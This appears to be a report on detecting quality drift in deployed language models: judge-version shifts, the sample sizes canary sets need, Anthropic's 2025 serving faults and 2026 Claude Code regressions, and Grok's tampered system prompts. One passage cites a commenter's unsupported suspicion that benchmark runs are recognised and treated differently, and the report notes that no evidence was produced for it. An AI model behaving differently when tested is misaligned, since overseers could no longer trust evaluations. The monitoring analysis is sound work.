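Adding scores also reduces statistical power, because each one adds false alarms. To keep the overall false alarm rate near 5% with twenty independent scores, an operator must cut each score's rate from 5% to 0.25%. This lowers the chance of catching a shift of three standard deviations in one score from 91% to 58%.

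### When the judge changes and the system does not

Tone and deference are hard to score with a simple rule, so operators usually have a model judge them, and changes to that judging model can shift the scores.

*Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, by Yuchen Zhu of Shanghai University, isolates this effect by keeping the answers fixed. Zhu saved outputs from models of three providers and had each provider's model judge the outputs of the other two, giving six groups of eight outputs, scored out of 10. The task required an answer in three sections, and an output that broke this structure counted as a "hard-break". The judges found 8 hard-breaks in 48 outputs when the task prompt stated the requirement explicitly and 34 when it was only implicit, and the mean score fell from 7.69 to 2.75.

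Zhu then changed the judge's prompt. For one group, Gemini outputs judged by ChatGPT, *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports these results on identical text:

| Version of the judge's prompt | Hard-breaks | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | 8 of 8 | 0.0 |
| v1 | 0 of 8 | 8.0 |
| v2 | 0 of 8 | 10.0 |

A monitoring dashboard would have shown this group going from complete failure to a perfect record. If v0 is also the baseline judge behind the earlier figures, as its number suggests, rescoring the group with v1 would cut the 34 hard-breaks to 26. The eight outputs come from a single pairing, so they show that such a swing can happen but not how often. Zhu advises operators to pin the judge version and never to pool scores from different versions.

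Larger samples can reveal smaller shifts. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro score about 1,500 answers, then replaced it as judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash to imitate a provider silently swapping the model behind a name. The mean helpfulness score rose by 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the original judge to be stricter lowered the mean by 0.152. Shifts of this size are more dangerous than Zhu's in one respect, because they look like plausible changes in quality. They can also hide a decline. If the product's helpfulness had fallen by 0.06 in the week of the swap, its average score would hardly have moved.

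An operator can separate the two causes by saving the old answers. Let A₀ and A₁ be the answers before and after, and J₀ and J₁ the average scores that the old and new judges give. Then

J₁(A₁) − J₀(A₀) = [J₁(A₁) − J₁(A₀)] + [J₁(A₀) − J₀(A₀)]

The first bracket is the change in the system, as the new judge measures it, and the second is the change in the judge. Suppose the average falls from 8.0 to 7.2, and the new judge gives the saved answers an average of 7.1. Then the change in the judge lowered the average by 0.9, while the system improved by 0.1.

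Li automates a similar check with "anchors", a fixed set of human-rated answers that the current judge keeps rescoring. A change in the product cannot affect them, so any lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. With 200 anchors, and one rescored for every five live answers, the method detected the model swap in all 60 simulated runs. With 50 anchors, and one rescored for every twenty live answers, it detected the swap in 4 of 60. The stricter prompt was harder to identify because it also made the product seem worse. At Li's best setting, the method correctly attributed the shift to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the product in the other ten. The human ratings must also remain valid, since people's standards can change too.

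Providers face the same difficulty with their own records. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare the new scores with those in earlier cards. Nineteen days after publishing the card, the company revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of health answers, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation.

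## Claude's serving faults of August and September 2025: errors in a fraction of requests

A canary set can have the right prompts and the right scorer and still miss a fault that affects only a small share of requests. Three such faults degraded answers from Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, attributes all three to the infrastructure that runs the models. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's graphics processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own Claude API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

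| Fault | Models | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to long-context servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August until a fix that rolled out between 4 and 18 September | 0.8% at first and 16% in the worst hour; at most 0.18% on Bedrock; under 0.0004% on Vertex AI |
| TPU servers chose corrupt tokens | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August; 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
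| Approximate top-k lost likely tokens | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) | Not published |

### How the faults worked

On 5 August, Anthropic's router began sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. Short requests misrouted to those servers got worse answers, though Anthropic does not explain why. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests there. The share of Sonnet 4 requests affected peaked at 16% on 31 August.

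About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted could still be much smaller. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, someone who sends 45 independently routed messages has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

The corrupt tokens came from a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed to the Claude API's TPU servers on 25 August. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that almost never fit the context. Some users who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some of the code Claude wrote contained obvious syntax errors. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an earlier status notice with matching dates for Opus. In the notice, Anthropic blamed a rollout of its inference stack, the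 software that runs the models, and said it had already reversed the rollout for Opus 4.1. If the notice describes the same fault, Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupt tokens for five days after Opus stopped.

The top-k fault came from an earlier workaround. Before Claude's software draws a token, it discards unlikely candidates and keeps those that together make up a set share of the probability, typically 99% or 99.9%. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU version occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature 0. The models computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, moved some steps to 32-bit arithmetic for speed. Probabilities of 0.4002 and 0.4005, for example, both round to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format but stay distinct in 32 bits. As a result, steps that should have found the same highest probability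 sometimes found different ones, and the top token was dropped. The engineers added a workaround for this problem.

In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the precision problem. It also removed the workaround, which it thought was no longer necessary. The workaround had been masking a separate bug in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most likely tokens but makes small errors among the least likely ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token.

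Losing the most probable word does the most damage when its probability is very high. Suppose the correct next word is "Paris", and the model gives it a probability of 95%, "Lyon" 3% and "Nice" 2%. Without "Paris", the software picks "Lyon" 60% of the time and "Nice" 40%, so the answer is always wrong. If the leading candidates are three synonyms with similar probabilities, losing one of them hardly matters.

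### How many calls it takes to meet a fault

A canary set could easily have missed the routing fault. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the product formula gives a probability of 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45%, that 100 independent calls would all reach the right servers. This report calculates the call counts below from the shares of requests that Anthropic published.

| Share of calls that show the fault | Chance that 100 calls all miss it | Calls for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
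|---|---|---|
| 16% (worst hour) | practically 0 | 18 |
| 0.8% (from 5 August) | 45% | 373 |
| 0.18% (peak on Bedrock) | 84% | about 1,660 |
| 0.08% (0.8%, if one affected answer in ten looks wrong) | 92% | about 3,740 |
| 0.0004% (upper limit on Vertex AI) | 99.96% | about 750,000 |

The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, since Anthropic has not published how often a misrouted answer was visibly worse. On Vertex AI, an operator making 100 calls a day would have needed about 20 years to make 750,000, but the fault lasted three weeks. Missing it there would have done little harm, because it affected fewer than four requests in a million.

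A test call can also hit a fault without revealing it. Thai characters almost never appear in an English answer from a healthy system, so a check for them can raise an alarm after a single hit. A misrouted answer that is merely wrong, however, looks like any other mistake. Suppose an operator makes 100 calls a day from 5 to 28 August, the healthy system passes 90% of them, and every misrouted answer fails. Over these 24 days, about 19 calls reach the wrong servers. This raises the expected number of failures from 240 to 257, but the standard deviation of the failure count is about 15, so the increase is hard to distinguish from chance variation.

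To detect this drop of 0.72 points with 95% probability, at a false alarm rate of 2.5%, the operator would need about 46,600 calls before the change and the same number after it. If misrouting spoils only one in ten of the answers it affects, the number rises to about 4.5 million calls in each period.

The change of 29 August made the fault much easier to detect. At the 16% rate, a run of 100 calls would produce about 24 failures instead of 10, nearly five standard deviations above normal. That rate applied only during the worst hour, however, so a daily run at another time would have shown a smaller rise.

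### Sticky routing

Anthropic's routing violated the formula's assumption that runs are independent, because it was "sticky". If the wrong server handled a request, the same server was likely to handle the follow-ups. A conversation that began on a correct server would presumably tend to stay there too, so a monitor that sent all its prompts in one conversation could keep getting answers unaffected by the fault.

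A simple model shows how much this matters. Let f be the share of misrouted requests and s the probability that a follow-up stays on a wrong server. For the share to remain at f, each follow-up in a conversation on a good server must move to a wrong one with probability

a = f(1 − s) / (1 − f)

The probability that all n messages in one conversation miss the fault is then

P(all miss) = (1 − f)(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹

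With f at 0.8% and s at an assumed 90%, a is about 0.08%. A monitor that sends 373 messages in one conversation then misses the fault 73% of the time, compared with 5% under independent routing. It needs about 3,700 messages, ten times as many, for a 95% chance of at least one hit.

Starting a new conversation for every prompt would restore the original figure if the router chose a server afresh each time. Anthropic describes the stickiness only for follow-ups, so it may not have affected a canary set of single questions. Other routing rules can link separate conversations, though. According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, the company stores intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt on individual machines for reuse. It routes requests partly by the machines' load and partly by a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the prompt's first tokens. A canary prompt has the same hash on every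 run, so its runs may tend to reach the same machine. If they do, the fixed wording that makes scores comparable over time also reduces the number of machines the set samples. This is an inference from the routing rule, and nobody has shown that it weakened a particular canary set.

Sticky routing also concentrated the harm on fewer users. If s is 90%, a conversation that reaches a wrong server stays there for ten messages on average. One developer could get repeated bad responses while a colleague using the same model and similar prompts noticed nothing. Anthropic did receive contradictory reports, which made the cause harder to find.

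### Mistakes that the model repaired

Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the problems that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a stray character gets into a program Claude is writing, Claude can run the program, see the error message and remove the character. The corrected code then passes a pass-or-fail test, even though the user has waited longer and paid for extra tokens. A scorer that counted failed attempts or unexpected characters would have detected the fault.

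Fault-injection experiments, in which researchers deliberately introduce hardware errors, show that errors can damage a model's output while lowering its pass-or-fail score only slightly. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit in every run of three open models, the largest with about 8.5 billion parameters. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by at most 4.25 points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 points on mathematics and programming. A fault that lowers accuracy by five points when it affects every run would lower it by only 0.04 points if it affected 0.8% of runs.

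Some of this apparent resilience came from the scoring method. On the multiple-choice tasks, the first token alone determined whether an answer was correct, so errors at later tokens barely affected the scores, however much they changed the rest of the text. Huang and colleagues also saw the DeepSeek model sometimes switch from English to Chinese, which resembles a symptom that some Claude users reported. Random bit flips in small models differ from Anthropic's faults, so the effects may not be the same size in Claude.

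*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter measure. It counts any token that differs from the fault-free output as corruption, even if the model recovers and its final answer is right. But this measure requires a system that always gives the same output when it is working correctly, which Claude's customers do not have.

### Why the prompt cannot reproduce the fault

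An operator who resends a prompt to confirm a bad answer may not see the fault again. With the top-k fault, Anthropic found that the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug's behaviour depended on the batch size, on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on.

As Thinking Machines points out, a server will return the same output if it receives exactly the same set of requests, but a single customer controls only one request in that set. A log of the prompt and the answer therefore lacks the information needed to reproduce the failure.

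Suppose the fault affects only batches of 33 to 40 requests, and a server spends 2% of its time at those sizes. Each live run of a canary prompt then has at most a 2% chance of showing the fault. An engineer who replays the prompt alone on an idle test server would never see it, however many times they ran it. The fault would also become more or less common as the load changed. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day, but such a bug could unintentionally make quality vary with either.

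The answer to a request can depend on earlier requests even when the server processes it alone. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes experiments that sent requests one at a time, so the batch could not vary. With caching off, the answers were identical token for token. When the server reused stored results for the beginning of a prompt, the answer could change, because the server then computed fewer of the prompt's tokens in one pass. An unchanged system may therefore compute a canary prompt differently when it runs the prompt again a minute later.

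The routines that made all 1,000 Feynman answers identical would also make failures easier to repeat, but they are slow. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that receives an eleventh request while processing ten. With ordinary routines, the server produces 931 tokens a second. If the new request needs repeatable results, all eleven must use the slower routines, and output drops to about 415 tokens a second. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why providers mostly reserve such routines for debugging.

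### What Anthropic relied on and what it changed

Before the faults, Anthropic checked infrastructure changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Engineers also made spot checks and released new software to small groups of users first. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It knew complaints were increasing but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes. When complaints spiked on 29 August, staff did not immediately suspect that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine.

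The overlap between the faults made this harder, because each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they had fewer failures to study. On 9 September, five weeks after the routing fault began, Anthropic used the incident's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), to thank users for detailed reports that had helped it find the bugs.

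Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with an exact version and moved some more operations to 32-bit arithmetic, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process and developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also promised better tools for investigating users' reports and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

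Continuous evaluation on production systems can detect routing faults, which an evaluation that bypasses the live router will never encounter, regardless of how many prompts it contains. But it still needs enough calls. A 100-item set that runs every hour takes about 19 days to make 46,600 calls, so under the earlier assumptions it would have reliably detected the 0.8% fault only a few days before the load-balancing change made it obvious. Evaluations through the API can also miss faults in the products built on it, such as those described in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), which did not affect the API.

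InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter, who noted an apparent absence of unit tests (automatic tests of individual pieces of code) and objected that Anthropic's remedy was to rely more on evaluations. His criticism is reasonable for the top-k fault, because engineers can compare an approximate operation with an exact one at thousands of batch sizes without sending any prompts. But the bug also depended on the surrounding operations, so a test of top-k in isolation might have passed. Such a test also would not have found the routing fault.

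OpenAI carried out a similar investigation a month later, after complaints about its programming agent, Codex. The Codex team's report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), says that the main product metrics had shown no immediate sign of trouble. The team eventually found a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens a model may choose so that its output follows a required format. The bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer and affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. A monitor that sampled sessions at random would have needed at least about 1,200 of them for a 95% chance of including an affected session.

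Besides using random samples, the Codex team upgraded its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that produced the answer. It also ran evaluations on each type of hardware separately, found slightly worse performance on some older machines and removed them. Testing each type separately makes far better use of the same number of calls. If the weak machines handle 1% of traffic, about three of 300 randomly routed calls will reach them, whereas a provider can send all 300 there directly. Customers cannot choose the machine, so they need more calls to test the weak ones equally well.

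## Claude Code in March and April 2026: changes in the product around the model

In spring 2026, Anthropic made its programming tool Claude Code worse without changing the models or the API. Users began complaining in early March, and on 23 April Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software between the user and the model. These changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents.

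A canary set run through the API would have shown no drift from any of these changes, and it would have been right about the API. A set run through Claude Code could have detected all three, but only under different conditions:

| Change | Dates | Set run through the API | Set run through Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | No change | Slightly lower scores, if the set used the default |
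| Earlier reasoning discarded on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | No change | Forgetful answers, but only in sessions resumed after an idle hour |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | No change | Shorter answers at once; a lower pass rate only after many runs |

A company can easily monitor the wrong path. One that built its own agent with the Agent SDK might have considered itself an API customer and tested only the API.

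### A decline that Anthropic had measured

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, Claude Code ran it at high effort. For some users, it thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. Anthropic tested medium effort and found slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. It made medium the default and explained the change in a message in the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic now calls the decision "the wrong tradeoff".

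The tests had detected the decline, and Anthropic had judged it acceptable. A canary set would have given an operator the same measurement, but the operator would still have had to decide whether the decline was acceptable. An average makes that harder to decide, because a small overall decline can be a large one for some users. Suppose 90 tasks in 100 are simple and keep a pass rate of 95%, while the pass rate on the ten hard ones falls from 60% to 45%. The overall pass rate falls by only 1.5 points, but someone who works only on hard problems sees a 15-point drop.

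The API had its own default effort level, which Anthropic gave as "high" when it launched Opus 4.6. Claude Code overrode that default by sending a value with each request. An API canary set that left effort unspecified would therefore have stayed at high throughout and missed the change. A set run through Claude Code could also have missed it if its operator had fixed the effort setting to keep results comparable, because the set would not have tested the default that most users get.

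People on the Pro plan could not undo the change to the default in Cowork or the desktop version of Claude, according to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026).

### A bug that needed an idle hour

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. It also caches processed text, which makes the next request cheaper, but the cache expires after a period of inactivity. Anthropic decided that when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code should drop the old reasoning once. The cache would have expired by then, and a shorter conversation would cost less to reprocess. After that, Claude Code was supposed to go back to sending the full reasoning history.

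Instead, it dropped the old reasoning on every remaining turn and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, it dropped the current turn's reasoning too. Claude kept working, but it repeated itself and made odd choices. The requests also kept missing the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

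The probability that one run shows the change, qₓ, was zero for a canary item that consisted of a single question, and for a forty-turn conversation without a break. Even the first turn after a break would normally not have revealed the bug, because the software was meant to drop the reasoning at that point. To reveal the bug, an item needed some initial work, a pause of more than an hour, at least two further turns, and a scorer that checked something the earlier reasoning had settled.

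For example, Claude might decide early in a session to leave a list in a file unsorted because another program relies on its order. Two turns after the pause, the user asks Claude to tidy the file. If the bug makes Claude sort the list in 30% of runs, all five runs in a test will miss it 17% of the time. Such a test takes over an hour, but waiting uses almost no compute, and many sessions can wait at once.

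Even this item might have missed the bug in practice. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic's engineers did not catch it when they tested public builds. If the suppression worked in 90% of sessions, qₓ would fall from 30% to 3%, and five runs would miss the bug 86% of the time. A test set may therefore need particular combinations of settings as well as particular prompts.

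Anthropic describes stale sessions as a corner case, but they were normal for Willison. He had 11 idle sessions open when he read the postmortem and estimated that he spent more time prompting in stale sessions than in recent ones. He is one unusually heavy user, and Anthropic has not published the share of sessions affected. But his account suggests that stale sessions, which the testers considered rare, may be common among the heaviest users.

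The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. An advantage of code review is that nobody has to guess which conversation will trigger a fault. However, in this test Anthropic already knew which code to examine, and it does not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code.

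### A length limit and a 3% drop

Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy. To counter this, Anthropic wrote an instruction for Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no regressions, and Anthropic released the instruction on 16 April. During its later investigation, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

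Anthropic does not state whether the broader set succeeded because it contained different tasks, which would mean that the earlier tests lacked coverage, or because it had more runs, which would mean that the earlier tests lacked statistical power.

The result could also be partly luck, since someone who runs many evaluations will usually find a drop in one of them. If chance produces a drop this large in 5% of comparisons, and the errors are independent, both models would drop in 0.25% of evaluations. In a set of twenty evaluations, there would be about a 5% chance that both models drop in at least one. The agreement between the two models makes a real effect likely but does not prove one.

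A canary set run through Claude Code would have recorded shorter answers almost immediately, but the instruction was meant to shorten them. A change in the pass rate would have been harder to attribute because, on the same day, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and raised Claude Code's default effort to "xhigh", a new level above high. A set that switched to the new model would have measured all of these changes together. A set that stayed on Opus 4.6 would have come closer to isolating the instruction, which also applied to that model.

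### How many runs a three-point fall takes

A drop of 3% is small compared with the normal variation in a pass rate. If p₁ is the pass rate before a change and p₂ the rate after it, the number of independent runs needed on each side is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 gives a false alarm rate of 5%, counting alarms for rises as well as falls, and the 0.84 gives a power of 80%. For a fall from 60% to 57%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.240 + 0.245) / 0.0009, or about 4,200 runs before the change and 4,200 after it. At 50 runs a day, each set of runs would take 85 days to collect, but the length limit lasted four days.

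The 60% baseline is an assumption, because Anthropic published neither the name of the evaluation nor its actual baseline. The postmortem also does not make clear whether "3%" means three percentage points or a relative fall of 3%. If it is relative, a score of 60% would fall to 58.2%, and detecting the change would take about 11,700 runs on each side.

Pairing can reduce these numbers. The operator runs the same items before and after the change and compares each item with itself. Most of the variation in an ordinary sample comes from some items being easy and others hard, and this part cancels out in the comparison. Let d be the fall in the pass rate and D the share of pairs in which one run passes and the other fails. The number of pairs needed is then approximately

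n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − d²) / d²

Suppose the model passes five-eighths of the items 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time, averaging 60%. If its pass rate on every item then falls by three points, D is about 19%, and 1,600 pairs are enough. If D were 10%, about 860 would be enough. If every item had the same 60% chance of passing, D would be 49% and pairing would not reduce the sample needed, because there would be no differences in difficulty to cancel.

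An operator with 50 items can reach 1,600 pairs by running each item 32 times on both sides of the comparison, but the result holds only for those 50 items.

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of each line. For a 50-line prompt, an 80% chance of detecting each three-point effect would require 81,600 runs per model, with 1,600 for each line and another 1,600 for the full prompt. Anthropic also promised gradual rollouts and said that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code, and neither measure depends on choosing the right test items in advance.

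### Evidence from users' logs

Until the postmortem appeared, outsiders had to work out for themselves whether anything had changed. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions habituation as a possible explanation for the complaints, since people who get used to a tool that once seemed magical start to notice its flaws. The postmortem shows that habituation can't explain all of them, though it may explain some. Anthropic also had trouble at first distinguishing the reports from normal variation in user feedback.

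The best-known outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. She filed a report on GitHub on 2 April, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that it covered 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo concluded that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing straight away. She found that reasoning depth had dropped by about 67% by late February and that the number of files read per edit had fallen from 6.6 to 2.0, according to Okoth (2026) in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*.

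Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, argued in the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* that Anthropic had begun to hide the model's reasoning from the interface, so the stored logs made it look as if the model was thinking less. This is a serious objection to the 67% figure, but it does not apply to the number of files read, which anyone can count from the tool calls.

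The dates also make it hard to treat the postmortem as confirmation of the report, because the 67% drop came before 4 March, when the first of Anthropic's three changes took effect. Cherny pointed to another change, made on 9 February, that let Opus 4.6 decide how long to think, but the postmortem does not list it as a mistake. A commenter in the thread who claimed to have written the report said the decline occurred at maximum effort with this feature turned off. If so, neither the feature nor the lower default effort level could have caused it. The reported symptoms closely match the three causes, as InfoQ says, but their timing does not.

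Logs also record changes in the users' work. One commenter suspected that Laurenzo's team had let dozens of agents write so much code that the project had become hard for any model to maintain. Another pointed out that Claude had written the report and so had analysed its own logs. Still, logs cover long and interrupted sessions that no canary set includes. They are useful only if they go back far enough, and the commenter who claimed authorship said that Claude Code deletes them after 20 days by default.

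A much larger figure came from Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the measure combined defects, security problems and completion rates, but gives neither the sample size nor the dates compared. Without those details, the figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's 3%.

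### A retest with different tasks

In April, BridgeMind, which runs a coding benchmark called BridgeBench, announced that it had proved Opus 4.6 had gotten worse. The model's accuracy on a hallucination test had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% within about a week. The computer scientist Paul Calcraft objected that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. Okoth reports that the score on the six shared tasks had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of one extra fabrication, and BridgeMind had not repeated the runs.

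If the overall score is a plain average of the tasks, the 24 new ones averaged about 64%. They were harder for the model than the original six, so the overall score would have fallen even if the model had stayed exactly the same. (The earlier score on the six tasks is 83.3% in BridgeMind's account and 87.6% in Calcraft's, so the two may have used different measures.)

Calcraft's objection defeats the claim of a 15-point decline, but six tasks run once cannot show that the model was stable either. The timing makes the retest even less informative about the faults that Anthropic later confirmed. Okoth's article appeared on 13 April, after Anthropic restored high effort and fixed the idle-session bug but before it added the length limit. A retest in the two days before that would have run when none of the three changes was active.

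### A daily tracker that stayed quiet

Marginlab, which describes itself as independent of the model developers, runs a daily test that is much closer to a canary set. It puts 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems, through Claude Code's command-line interface (*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*). The benchmark's public set has 731 tasks (CAIS, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).

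StanAngeloff reported in another Hacker News thread, *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, that the tracker's status was "Nominal" on 6 April. The lower effort default and the idle-session bug were both active that day.

The tracker's alarm thresholds partly explain the result. Marginlab requires a change of about 13.8 points for a single day's 50 runs, 4.8 points for 350 runs and 2.3 points for 1,400. A true fall of three points would cross the daily threshold on about 6% of days, compared with 2.5% if nothing had changed. It would cross the threshold for 1,400 runs nearly 75% of the time, but a fall of one point would do so only about 13% of the time. If Marginlab used the default effort, the lack of an alarm is moderate evidence against a fall of three points or more on tasks of this kind. It provides almost no evidence against the "slightly lower"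 intelligence that Anthropic had measured.

The tracker would have missed the idle-session bug at any sample size unless some of its tasks included a long pause. One commenter suggested instead that Anthropic might recognise benchmark runs and give them more thinking. Nobody in the thread produced evidence for this, and it isn't needed to explain why the tracker reported no drift.

Marginlab's tracker can flag a decline. In an earlier thread, *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, qwesr123 pointed to a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the previous month. But the effect of the 16 April length limit would have been hard to detect. The tracker makes 200 runs in four days, enough to detect a three-point fall about 13% of the time. Opus 4.7 also arrived on the same day as the limit, and Marginlab's policy is to use the newest model, as quoted in FeedBagel's *Independent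 Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*.

The difference between the models could easily have hidden the damage. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown reports SWE-Bench Pro baselines of about 54% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for Opus 4.7. Brown sells access to competing models and has an interest in showing that they drift, so his figures need independent confirmation. If they are roughly right, a three-point loss in Opus 4.7's score would still have left it eight points above Opus 4.6, instead of eleven.

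When an operator runs a canary set through the product, the product may choose which model answers. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 later in 2026, Claude Code sent prompts to the weaker Opus 4.8 if its safety classifiers had flagged them. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that the switch appeared in a separate log entry, not in the answer. An operator who saved only the answers could have blamed the model for a decline caused by stricter classifiers.

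### Grok's altered prompts

A change to a system prompt can also affect only one product. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt for the bot that xAI's chatbot Grok uses to answer users on the social network X. The new prompt told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

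The effect extended to questions unrelated to politics. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how Grok began to discuss claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when a user asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary. A canary set posted to the bot on X could have detected this with almost any question. A set run through xAI's developer interface might have missed it, because the company's statement concerned only the bot on X and the altered prompt may not have applied elsewhere.

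Timing also mattered because the behaviour stopped within hours. If it lasted twelve hours, a canary set run once a day at a random time would have had a 50% chance of running while the altered prompt was active.

An earlier change, in February 2025, would have been harder to detect with general questions. Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Engadget reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. To catch this, a canary set would have needed an item about those accusations and a scorer that checked which sources Grok used.

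After the May incident, xAI promised a 24-hour monitoring team and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, according to IT-Online. Comparing two versions of a published prompt takes one run and no statistics, so it can reveal a changed instruction much faster than a canary set can. But it works only if the published prompt matches the one in use. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI acknowledged that whoever made the May change had circumvented its review process. A similar edit could also be missing from the published prompt.

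## Detecting model changes with one-letter prompts and near-tied answers

Marginlab's tracker and Anthropic's own evaluations measured how well a system performed, and confirming a three-point fall in a pass rate takes thousands of runs. An operator who only wants to know whether the model has changed needs far less testing, sometimes with a single letter as the prompt.

Fine-tuning usually adjusts all of a model's weights. Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, and pruning, which sets some of them to zero, also act throughout the model. A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change made for one kind of request should slightly shift the answers to all others, including one-letter prompts. If that is right, a canary set can detect a change to the weights without including an item that triggers the changed behaviour, which removes most of the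 coverage problem for such changes.

### Comparing two systems on a list of prompts

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, described a way to check whether a company that rents out an open model really serves the published version. The tester collects answers from the published model, P, and from the rented service, Q. P can also be the same service at an earlier date, which turns the method into a test for drift. The tester first chooses a distribution π over prompts, then tests whether

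π(x)P(y | x) = π(x)Q(y | x)

for every prompt x and answer y. Here π(x) is the probability of sending prompt x. It is zero for any prompt that is not on the list, so the equation holds there whatever the two systems do. Two travel assistants can count as equal on questions about holiday flights and still differ on visas.

To compare the two sets of answers, Gao and colleagues use a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

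MMD = (average similarity within P's answers) + (average similarity within Q's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between P's answers and Q's)

The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions where they have the same token. If systems P and Q are identical, an answer from P resembles answers from Q as much as it resembles other answers from P, so the distance between the systems differs from zero only by chance.

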